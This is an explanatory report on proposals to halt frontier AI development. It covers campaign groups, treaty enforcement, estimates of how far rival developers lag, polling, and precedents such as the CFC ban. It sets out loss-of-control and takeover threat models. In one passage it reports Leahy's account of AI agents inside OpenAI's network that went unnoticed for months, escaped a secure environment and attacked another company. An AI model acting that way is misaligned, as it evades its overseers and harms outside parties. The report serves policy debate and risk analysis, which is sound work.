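# Halting AI by international agreement: whether states could enforce it, and what happens to activists who act without them

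## What a halt is, who wants one, and why the state comes into it

A halt to AI is a legally binding stop to the development of more capable AI systems, either temporary (a pause) or lasting (a ban). Campaigners have called for one since 2023, and some legislators have joined them, because they fear that AI much more capable than people would escape human control and might kill everyone. Most of them want an international halt and hope to achieve it through a halt coalition, a group of states that agree to stop this work at home and prevent it elsewhere. Many others, including AI researchers, think the fear is baseless or that a halt would sacrifice too much.

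A binding halt would have to be enforced. Inspectors would have to enter data centres, courts would have to punish violators, and some campaigners accept armed force as a last resort. The dispute is therefore partly about what states are able to stop and whether they have a right to stop it.

### Training, chips and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies make them by training. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Connor Leahy, the US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, said that engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI system is closer to something they grow. To train a system, they run huge amounts of data through a neural network, a program containing billions of numbers, and an automatic procedure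 adjusts those numbers until the results improve. Nobody can tell from the final numbers why the system works. Leahy repeated an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3% of what goes on inside.

The size of a training run is the number of FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations such as multiplications, that it uses. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 10^25 FLOPs to train, and several proposals for a halt set their threshold there. Ordinary computers are far too slow for this, so companies use AI chips, which do enormous numbers of operations at once. People usually measure quantities of AI chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia. At full speed, an H100 does about 10^15 operations per second, so it would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand would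 need about 12 days, or several weeks in practice, because chips sit idle part of the time. Frontier training therefore needs big data centres full of scarce hardware, and people who want to stop it tend to focus on the hardware first.

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but many leading AI companies say they aim to build it in the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar, which Morgan (2026) defines as AI as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Some campaigners want to stop at AGI, and others only at superintelligence.

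### The fear of losing control, and the case against it

Leahy's argument starts from those unreadable numbers. Companies now train their systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded when the outcome is good. It learns whatever earns the reward, which can include behavior its developers never intended and do not know how to remove. These systems also act as agents, carrying out tasks on computers and networks without a person directing each step, and because they are software, anyone who has one can run a million copies. If an AI became as good at building AI as the best engineers, its copies could build a better system, which could build a better one still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Leahy argues that people would end up facing systems that beat them at commerce, science and military strategy, and that pursue goals nobody chose.

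Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) add in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, so the methods have to work the first time they are used on AI strong enough to do it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject nearly all of this. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting against humanity. They argue that a theory that fits friendly and hostile behaviour equally well predicts nothing. They also attack the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can only select genes, which hold none of what an animal learns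 in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every number in the network directly. They think training is more like upbringing, which is fairly predictable. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will probably condemn it too. Finally, they see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI too weak to matter and AI too strong to resist. They note that Microsoft is hard to switch off but cannot take over the world. They say AI will pass through the same middle ground, where engineers can find and fix faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

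Much of the disagreement is about how long that middle ground lasts and whether faults show up in it. A reader who replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today is weak evidence. Recursive self-improvement, if it happens, would also shorten the time for repairs. One incident bears on both points. By Leahy's account, a swarm of AI agents inside OpenAI's network worked together for months without anyone noticing, broke out of a secure environment and attacked another company. The damage was very small and OpenAI could learn from the incident, as Barnett and colleagues would expect of the middle ground. But because the agents went unnoticed for months, it is hard to be confident that people will catch each fault in time.

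Someone can also take the danger seriously and still oppose a halt, because a halt would delay or prevent some of AI's benefits and could give up a lead over rivals. Greg Casar, a US congressman who wants to ban superintelligence, still talks about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. President Donald Trump, who opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, argued in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If he is right, a country that stops while a rival carries on loses much more than a few years of new products. Even PauseAI (2024), a protest movement that wants a worldwide pause, warns that a badly designed one can backfire.

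How much society would give up depends heavily on the kind of halt. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's tools in use. Stop AI, a civil disobedience group in San Francisco, wants to phase out nearly every system that uses neural networks, arguing that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". Objections to that plan do not necessarily apply to the narrower ban.

### One company, one country, or all of them

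People use the word "pause" for at least three arrangements. The loosest is a company's own decision to slow down. The leading companies could in theory do this at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but they compete with one another, they want to make money, and the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

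Their bosses partly agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on September 12, 2026. Amodei published the most detailed plan. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). But the wider proposals depend on rivals and governments joining in, and a voluntary pause is not a halt in the strict sense, since no law prevents a company from speeding up again.

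A national moratorium has the force of law, but only within one country, so it could not by itself close a laboratory in another. In September 2026 Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* cautions that bills brought by individual members without the government very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, and that the government answered that it was not the right approach.

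An international halt is meant to fill that gap. States would agree by treaty to stop the work on their own territory, check on one another, and deal jointly with outsiders. Aaron Scher of MIRI gave the basic reason in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, arguing that if superintelligence threatens people everywhere no matter where it is built, an agreement with gaps protects nobody. Scher's second reason was that under a plan where American companies race ahead of China and then use their lead to work on safety, the lead might last only a couple of months.

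### Who is asking, and what they let their members do

PauseAI asks for a treaty that all UN member states would sign, and for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI wanted to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone could guarantee their safety. According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, its volunteers hold protests, write to and meet politicians, and try to inform the public. Everyone who joins a protest accepts a code of conduct that requires nonviolence and compliance with all applicable laws.

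ControlAI mostly briefs lawmakers and journalists and helps members of the public write to their representatives. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. These are the group's own figures, and supporting a campaign statement commits a legislator to much less than voting for a criminal law. ControlAI's demand is narrower than PauseAI's because it targets superintelligence rather than everything above GPT-4, but Leahy still wants governments to treat the creation of superintelligence as they would treat a private company's attempt to build a nuclear bomb. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks the Canadian government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime.

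MIRI is a research institute, so what it allows its members to do at protests is barely an issue. Its main contribution is a draft treaty setting out how states might carry out and police a halt.

Stop AI grew out of PauseAI. According to Morgan, its founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, met through PauseAI but wanted to use direct action, which that group forbids. Stop AI's 2025 proposal asks governments to ban AGI permanently and destroy existing general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4. It also proposes an eventual limit of 10^12 FLOP for anything with a neural network, and compares this with the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The comparison confuses a speed with a total. Watson's figure was in operations per second, whereas a training limit counts all the operations used, and an H100 performs 10^12 operations in about a thousandth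 of a second. Read literally, the limit would rule out almost every neural network in use. Stop AI's members block roads and chain office doors, which has led to arrests and a jail sentence. They pledge never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does.

PauseAI and Stop AI have both drawn the line at GPT-4, but they have opposite rules about breaking the law. How much AI development a group wants to stop is a poor predictor of how it will behave outside a company's offices.

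### From the 2023 letter to the marches of 2026

In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the stop to be "verifiable" but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not explain how it would be verified. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the companies would not agree to one. The companies carried on, and two months later the heads of several of them signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

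The next big appeal, published by the Future of Life Institute on October 22, 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It went further than the earlier appeal by dropping the six-month limit and the idea that companies should get the first chance to stop by themselves. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute later counted 71,390 signatures. The statement leaves open who would enforce the prohibition and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

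A coalition that included Public Citizen and National Nurses United called a walkout across the United States for October 20, 2026, to "freeze AI" (Irreplaceable, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a march in London on November 21. That was small for a London march but large for PauseAI UK, whose organiser recalls in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the group's biggest protest had once drawn fewer than 50. Hundreds more marched to Downing Street on December 5 with Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug UK, as Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, and many of them were concerned about data centres' energy use as well as control of AI.

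### The state's monopoly on force

Nearly all of these people end up asking the state to act. The classic account of what makes the state special is the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which defines the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others, such as bodyguards and people fighting off an attacker, may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber used "legitimate" descriptively, to mean that people by and large accept the state's claim. Philosophers more often mean that the state has the right to make and enforce rules, whether or not people accept that it does, and that is the sense that matters for judging a halt.

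A government can send the police to close a data centre on its own territory if the law allows it. There is no world police force, so a treaty's members have to enforce it themselves.

This leaves three questions that campaigners and critics often run together.

Whether a halt can be enforced depends more on chips, inspectors and money than on anyone's rights. PauseAI points out that Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for AI training, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. It infers that if any one of the three paused, the whole industry would have to. This is an overstatement, because the chips already in data centres would keep working, but a cut in supply would certainly hurt the industry.

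Whether a halt may be enforced is a question of legitimacy as well as law. The Dutch government might well find a lawful way to stop ASML's exports, but it could still face the complaint that a country of 18 million people had decided the future of a technology for eight billion, hardly any of whom can vote in Dutch elections. No Dutch statute can resolve that complaint. The Future of Life Institute's demand for public buy-in also concerns legitimacy, because the public could refuse even a perfectly safe system.

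PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI all say that governments may enforce a halt. Stop AI's position is less clear. It calls the US government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI, but it still asks governments to pass and carry out the ban, and it describes its blockades mainly as a way to win over the public. In the same proposal, it also claims that a small group could "very easily stop" AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. A private group that used blockades this way would be enforcing a ban that no legislature has passed, rather than trying to persuade the public.

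## Deciding what has to be stopped

Someone who wants to stop AI development could target a researcher, a company, a data centre, a country's industry or the supply of chips. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, argued that stopping a single researcher, company or country would achieve almost nothing, because only a halt that applies everywhere can prevent superintelligence. He wrote the essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and wanted to explain why such attacks could not work. But most of his reasoning applies equally to lawful measures that cover only one company or one country.

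### Why a halt might have to be universal

Yudkowsky argues that how widely a product needs to be regulated depends on whom it endangers. If it endangers only customers who know the risk, he would usually leave the matter to them and the seller. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, different cities and countries can try different rules, and people can choose where to live. He thinks superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, so even if every country except Iceland banned its development, a data centre in Iceland could still produce the system that kills everyone. This assumes that nobody could control such a system, and anyone who rejects that assumption can reject the argument at this point.

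He then argues that no individual matters much. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. No single researcher holds a vital secret either. If the person about to make the next discovery dropped out, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

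Companies are replaceable for a similar reason. Nvidia can sell every AI chip it makes, so if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its share of the chips. The number of chips limits AI development, while land for data centres is plentiful.

Finally, Yudkowsky thinks that stopping only some AI research would save no one. Preventing one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler than it would have been, but closing 5% of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later. The extra time would be less than 5%, because research does not speed up or slow down in proportion to the number of researchers. He concludes that the ban must be "uniform and universal", with states enforcing it by law.

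The claim about researchers is probably the weakest. Companies would hardly pay the "enormous salaries" Yudkowsky mentions if they could easily find someone just as good. But he only needs to show that others would get to the same place a few months later. That is easier to believe, and the question then is how long the delay would be.

### How long a partial halt would last

Suppose the leading developer is going to build superintelligence at time T, and the next developer always reaches the leader's level after a lag of g. If the leader stops, the next developer builds it at T + g, so the halt delays superintelligence by g, whatever T is. If several developers stop, g is the lag of the most advanced one still working.

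Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated this lag alongside MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If the United States stopped alone, they thought the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. If China stopped too, they thought the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

A more recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), found a shorter gap between the best closed models available to the public and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

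Suppose, for illustration, that American companies were going to build superintelligence on January 1, 2030, but all of them stopped. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would build it in early April 2030 by Raschka's figure, or around July by MIRI's. If China stopped too, someone else would build it around the start of 2032.

The lag depends a lot on how people measure it. Raschka's figure was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One possible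 reason is that developers train their models to do well on the public tests.

At the other extreme, a United Nations University summary reports that the gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. Its evidence is the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, the top models of six American and Chinese companies were within 25 points of each other. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 25-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 54% of the time. Although the leaderboard reflects reasonably well which chatbots people like, it is a poor guide to which ones could help build superintelligence.

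The lag also varies by skill. Raschka puts Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, 95 days behind at its release. But British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The most important skill for a halt is probably AI research, since that would drive recursive self-improvement, and a general index may not show how large the gap in that skill is.

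### Why the real delay could be longer or shorter

Raschka could compare only models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, used a chart from the evaluation group METR to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones, on average, between late February and late September 2026. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in 2026 by eight points on Epoch's own capability index, or four months. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic's private lead was two or three months. An American halt might then gain five or six months instead of three. But Moonshot may also have private models, which would reduce the difference.

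Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies' internal models to get further ahead of their released ones. Preparing a model for release takes a lot of work, which a company racing to improve its own systems would rather skip.

Unreleased models also affect what a halt has to cover. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that their companies' unreleased models are too unsafe to release, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. A ban on releasing these models would still let the companies use them to build stronger ones. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop training before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards governments would have to control both how people run it and how they train the next one.

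The simple sum also assumes that followers would keep up their pace with nobody ahead of them. They might slow down, because a leader shows its rivals which methods work, and rivals can use its public models for their own research. Patel suggests that companies might make their released models refuse to do frontier AI research for this reason. If followers rely heavily on this help, a stop by the leader would slow them down, and the delay would be longer than the lag. But the delay would be shorter if the leader's researchers took jobs with the followers, as Yudkowsky expects.

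The supply of chips could also change the result in either direction. If American companies stopped training, foreign developers would have more computing power than they do now if Nvidia sold them the chips those companies would have bought, but less if the United States restricted exports at the same time.

A developer with no new chips would still keep improving its AI, because researchers keep finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do what would take 2.7 million today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A halt that limited the size of training runs but not this research would therefore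 get weaker every year. This is why MIRI wants to restrict some research too, although Scher and colleagues admit that doing so is "normally a bad idea".

### Is a short delay worth having?

Yudkowsky treats a delay of a few months as nearly worthless. One reader who replied to the essay disagreed, writing that if Google were in front and its AI laboratory closed, people might gain months in which to pass global laws or make breakthroughs in safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also wants to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough.

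Stopping 5% of AI research could make it slightly more likely that everyone survives, though Yudkowsky is right that it would not save 5% of humanity. Suppose each month of delay brought a 1% chance that governments would agree on a worldwide halt. Three months would give a 3% chance of a halt, and two years about 21%. The 1% is made up, but for short delays the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the time gained, much as the benefit of closing coal-fired power stations grows with the number closed.

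Yudkowsky could reply that the monthly chance is close to zero unless people are already working on a general halt. Campaigners who spend time on closing one laboratory have less time to work on a treaty. This is a good reason to prefer campaigns that do both, but the months still have some value.

A more serious problem is that a delay might let a worse developer take the lead. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the size of the risk depends heavily on its developers' choices. If the next developer were five percentage points more likely to lose control of its system, stopping the current leader for a 3% chance of a worldwide halt would be a bad trade. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race, which is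 a reason for caution when Amodei says how it should be run. For Yudkowsky, the comparison between developers hardly matters, because he thinks no company is anywhere near careful enough.

### Precedents and bottlenecks

A local law can also help by changing what other countries do. When the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, he told them that superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. The original version would mostly have moved the work abroad, but the export ban would give other countries a reason to copy the law, at least if they needed American chips and could not make their own.

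The reader who defended short delays also argued that local efforts set a precedent that makes it easier for others to act, and could lead to a group of like-minded countries pushing for a global agreement. Another reader replied that some local efforts make a coalition harder to build. A demand for a universal halt is compatible with starting small. MIRI itself proposes to reach its treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, because arms control agreements have usually developed that way.

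Yudkowsky's precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union supported despite their hostility. This is good evidence that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so without any gaps, because the effort slowed the spread a great deal but never fully stopped it. Yudkowsky mentions that North Korea may have around 50 bombs. The world has survived an extra nuclear state, but on his premises it would not survive a single superintelligence.

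Chip suppliers are the clearest exception to the claim that everyone is replaceable. If there is a buyer waiting for every chip, taking away the chips changes much more than taking away one buyer, whose chips would go to someone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. That is far longer than the lag between laboratories. A law aimed at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would also have fewer targets than one aimed at every laboratory.

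MIRI's draft is less strict. It would let existing chips keep running today's AI under monitoring, so a country could break out of the agreement sooner. Stopping only new production would also leave those chips in place, and better methods would make each of them more useful. Control over suppliers therefore helps most if governments use it early and also find the chips that already exist.

### Which partial measures help

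To judge a partial measure, it helps to ask whether the same people and chips could do the same work elsewhere, and whether the measure makes the next developer easier to stop.

| Measure | What happens to the work | Contribution to a general halt |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops | Rivals hire its staff and buy its chips | Little, unless rivals follow |
| A city or region bans new data centres | Developers build elsewhere | Little delay, but it may build support |
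| The United States stops but still exports chips | Chinese developers catch up, with more chips than before | Months at most, with a risk of putting a less careful developer in front |
| The United States stops and restricts chip exports | Chinese developers catch up with fewer chips | A longer delay, and a reason for other countries to adopt the same rules |
| The United States and China stop | Developers in other countries carry on | Perhaps two years, and much more power to bring in the rest |
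| Suppliers stop making AI chips | Developers use the chips they have | Slows everyone, but less each year |

According to Patel, Amodei has suggested a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel would also make them release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way, so that outsiders could see what it can do. Brinton wants a similar rule and thinks the United States could adopt it and keep its lead over China.

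Whether that is true depends on how far foreign rivals lag behind. A company that made no progress during the wait would lose 60 to 90 days to them with every new model. If its lead was 93 days, it would still be ahead after one wait but not after two. In practice it would lose less, because its staff and older models would keep working. But unless China adopted the same rule, or chip controls slowed Chinese developers by about as much, each wait would still shorten the lead.

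## Winning political support for a halt

Yudkowsky thinks only law can prevent extinction, but legislators would have to want to pass it. In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman (2026) complains that many people who agree with Yudkowsky seem to expect politicians to support such a law on their own once AI becomes frightening enough. Kuperman thinks politicians will act only if they fear losing their seats.

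Public support may not be enough to win a halt, since other popular policies have stalled. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it is still illegal under federal law. Since 1999, more Americans have wanted to end the embargo on Cuba than to keep it, but it is still in place. Asbestos-linked illnesses kill thousands of Americans a year, yet the government did not ban chrysotile, a type of asbestos known to cause cancer, until 2024. AI may be even harder to regulate, because it is complicated and its makers lobby against regulation. Kuperman adds that politicians are safer from automation than almost anyone, since an AI system cannot legally run for office.

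PauseAI had a similar experience when it held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

Kuperman proposes that campaigners spend less time lobbying politicians and more time replacing them, starting with a presidential run by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. One reader objected that lobbying would be the better plan if it gave a 10% chance that the next president, whoever won, would accept a treaty, while backing a sympathetic outsider gave a 1% chance of electing that outsider. Kuperman replied that campaigners can do both, and that lobbying will not work until an election campaign has shown politicians that voters care. This reply is sound in general, but a candidate who wins very few votes could convince politicians that voters do not care.

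Voters' concern seems to help a movement stop a technology, but so do agreement among experts, a visible accident, divisions within the industry, a tolerable economic cost, and a rule whose violations can be detected.

### What voters say they want

In September 2026 Data for Progress asked likely voters about Sanders and Casar's plan to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with 63% support among Republicans. But when a June poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had likely voters choose between the two, 66% chose mandatory safety standards and only 21% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's.

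These results are compatible, because a voter can prefer a pause to the present situation and still prefer strict rules to a pause. In the June poll, respondents preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The institute also asked about a ban on local data centres, which 57% chose over a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% chose over one with safeguards.

A halt is therefore popular mainly when the alternative is doing nothing. Legislators who oppose a halt can propose standards instead, and could win over many of the people who told Data for Progress they wanted a pause.

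Campaigners might win more support by asking for proof of control than by asking for a ban. The standards in the June poll required companies to prevent AI from evading human control, and 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. If no company could show that it can control such AI, the rule would amount to a ban on superintelligence.

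Other polls suggest that people are more willing to slow AI than to stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold that view. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reads "Americans want to slow development but not stop it". Superintelligence is less popular than AI in general. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of voters oppose companies building it. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, found that just under two-thirds of adults would support an immediate pause on advanced AI.

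| Pollster and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, about 25% right, 8% too slow |
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
| Data for Progress, published September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
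| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, same poll | The same voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Future of Life Institute, published October 2025 | US adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds for |

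American opinion has been moving against AI. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Gallup found that attitudes cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. A worldwide halt would also need support in China and other countries.

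### Whether they vote on it

People who tell pollsters that AI should slow down will change their vote over it only if they care about it more than about prices or immigration and see a difference between the candidates. Many see no difference. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first big test. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped to shape important races as the Democrats won Congress. The AI industry spent mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on an election but cannot give money to candidates. Super PACs from the cryptocurrency and AI industries together spent $250 million, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). By the morning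 after the election, their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

The results show that the industry could not buy the seats it wanted, which is good news for campaigners, but they do not show that voters wanted a halt. White's totals combine two industries. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, but it was a bad year for Republicans generally, and some would have lost anyway. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

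Voters who are angry about AI often object to something other than the technology itself, such as a new data centre nearby. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, while 21% supported them. Local opposition often comes from worries about energy bills and effects on the neighbourhood. A politician can satisfy these voters by making companies pay for their own electricity or build somewhere else, and neither would slow AI much.

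Still, a candidate can link concerns about AI models and data centres. William Lawrence, who wants to pause both, won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan in August, partly by appealing to fears about data centres. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed their tactics before the election because of a backlash in both parties.

### How people stopped other technologies

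The best precedent for a worldwide halt is the phase-out of CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the idea, and the United States introduced its first bans in the late 1970s. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to deep cuts in CFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

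The campaigners against CFCs had nearly everything in their favour. Scientists who advised US agencies pressed for a strict treaty. In Britain, Friends of the Earth organised a boycott, and the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. DuPont, a leading producer, realised that it could make more money from substitutes if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. By one estimate, following the Montreal Protocol alone would have cost the United States $21 billion and brought it $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cheating is also detectable, because CFCs collect in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

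Germany gave up nuclear power with fewer of these advantages. The Green party grew out of the anti-nuclear movement and entered government in 1998, and its coalition decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the power stations, a change expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Huge protests followed in Germany, the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and Merkel reversed course. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices.

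Campaigns against genetically modified (GM) crops had both successes and failures. European opinion turned against the crops between 1996 and 1999, and by 1999 governments had informally stopped approving new ones, although no GM crop had caused a disaster. Campaigners benefited from the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which had nothing to do with GM crops but made people distrust what scientists and companies were doing to animals and food. Campaigners talked less about risk than about injustice, and nicknamed the American company Monsanto "Monsatan".

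The campaign against GM crops failed in the United States, where biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Campaigners also had political advantages in Europe. National governments had a say in approvals, and Green parties were in government in France and Germany, whereas an American federal agency had less reason to follow public opinion. Europe now grows about 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

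If superintelligence is dangerous wherever it is built, a halt in only some countries would fail. American farmers kept planting GM crops despite the success of opposition in Europe, and France kept its reactors after Germany closed its own. Of these cases, only the CFC rules worked worldwide, and they had the firmest scientific agreement and the lowest cost.

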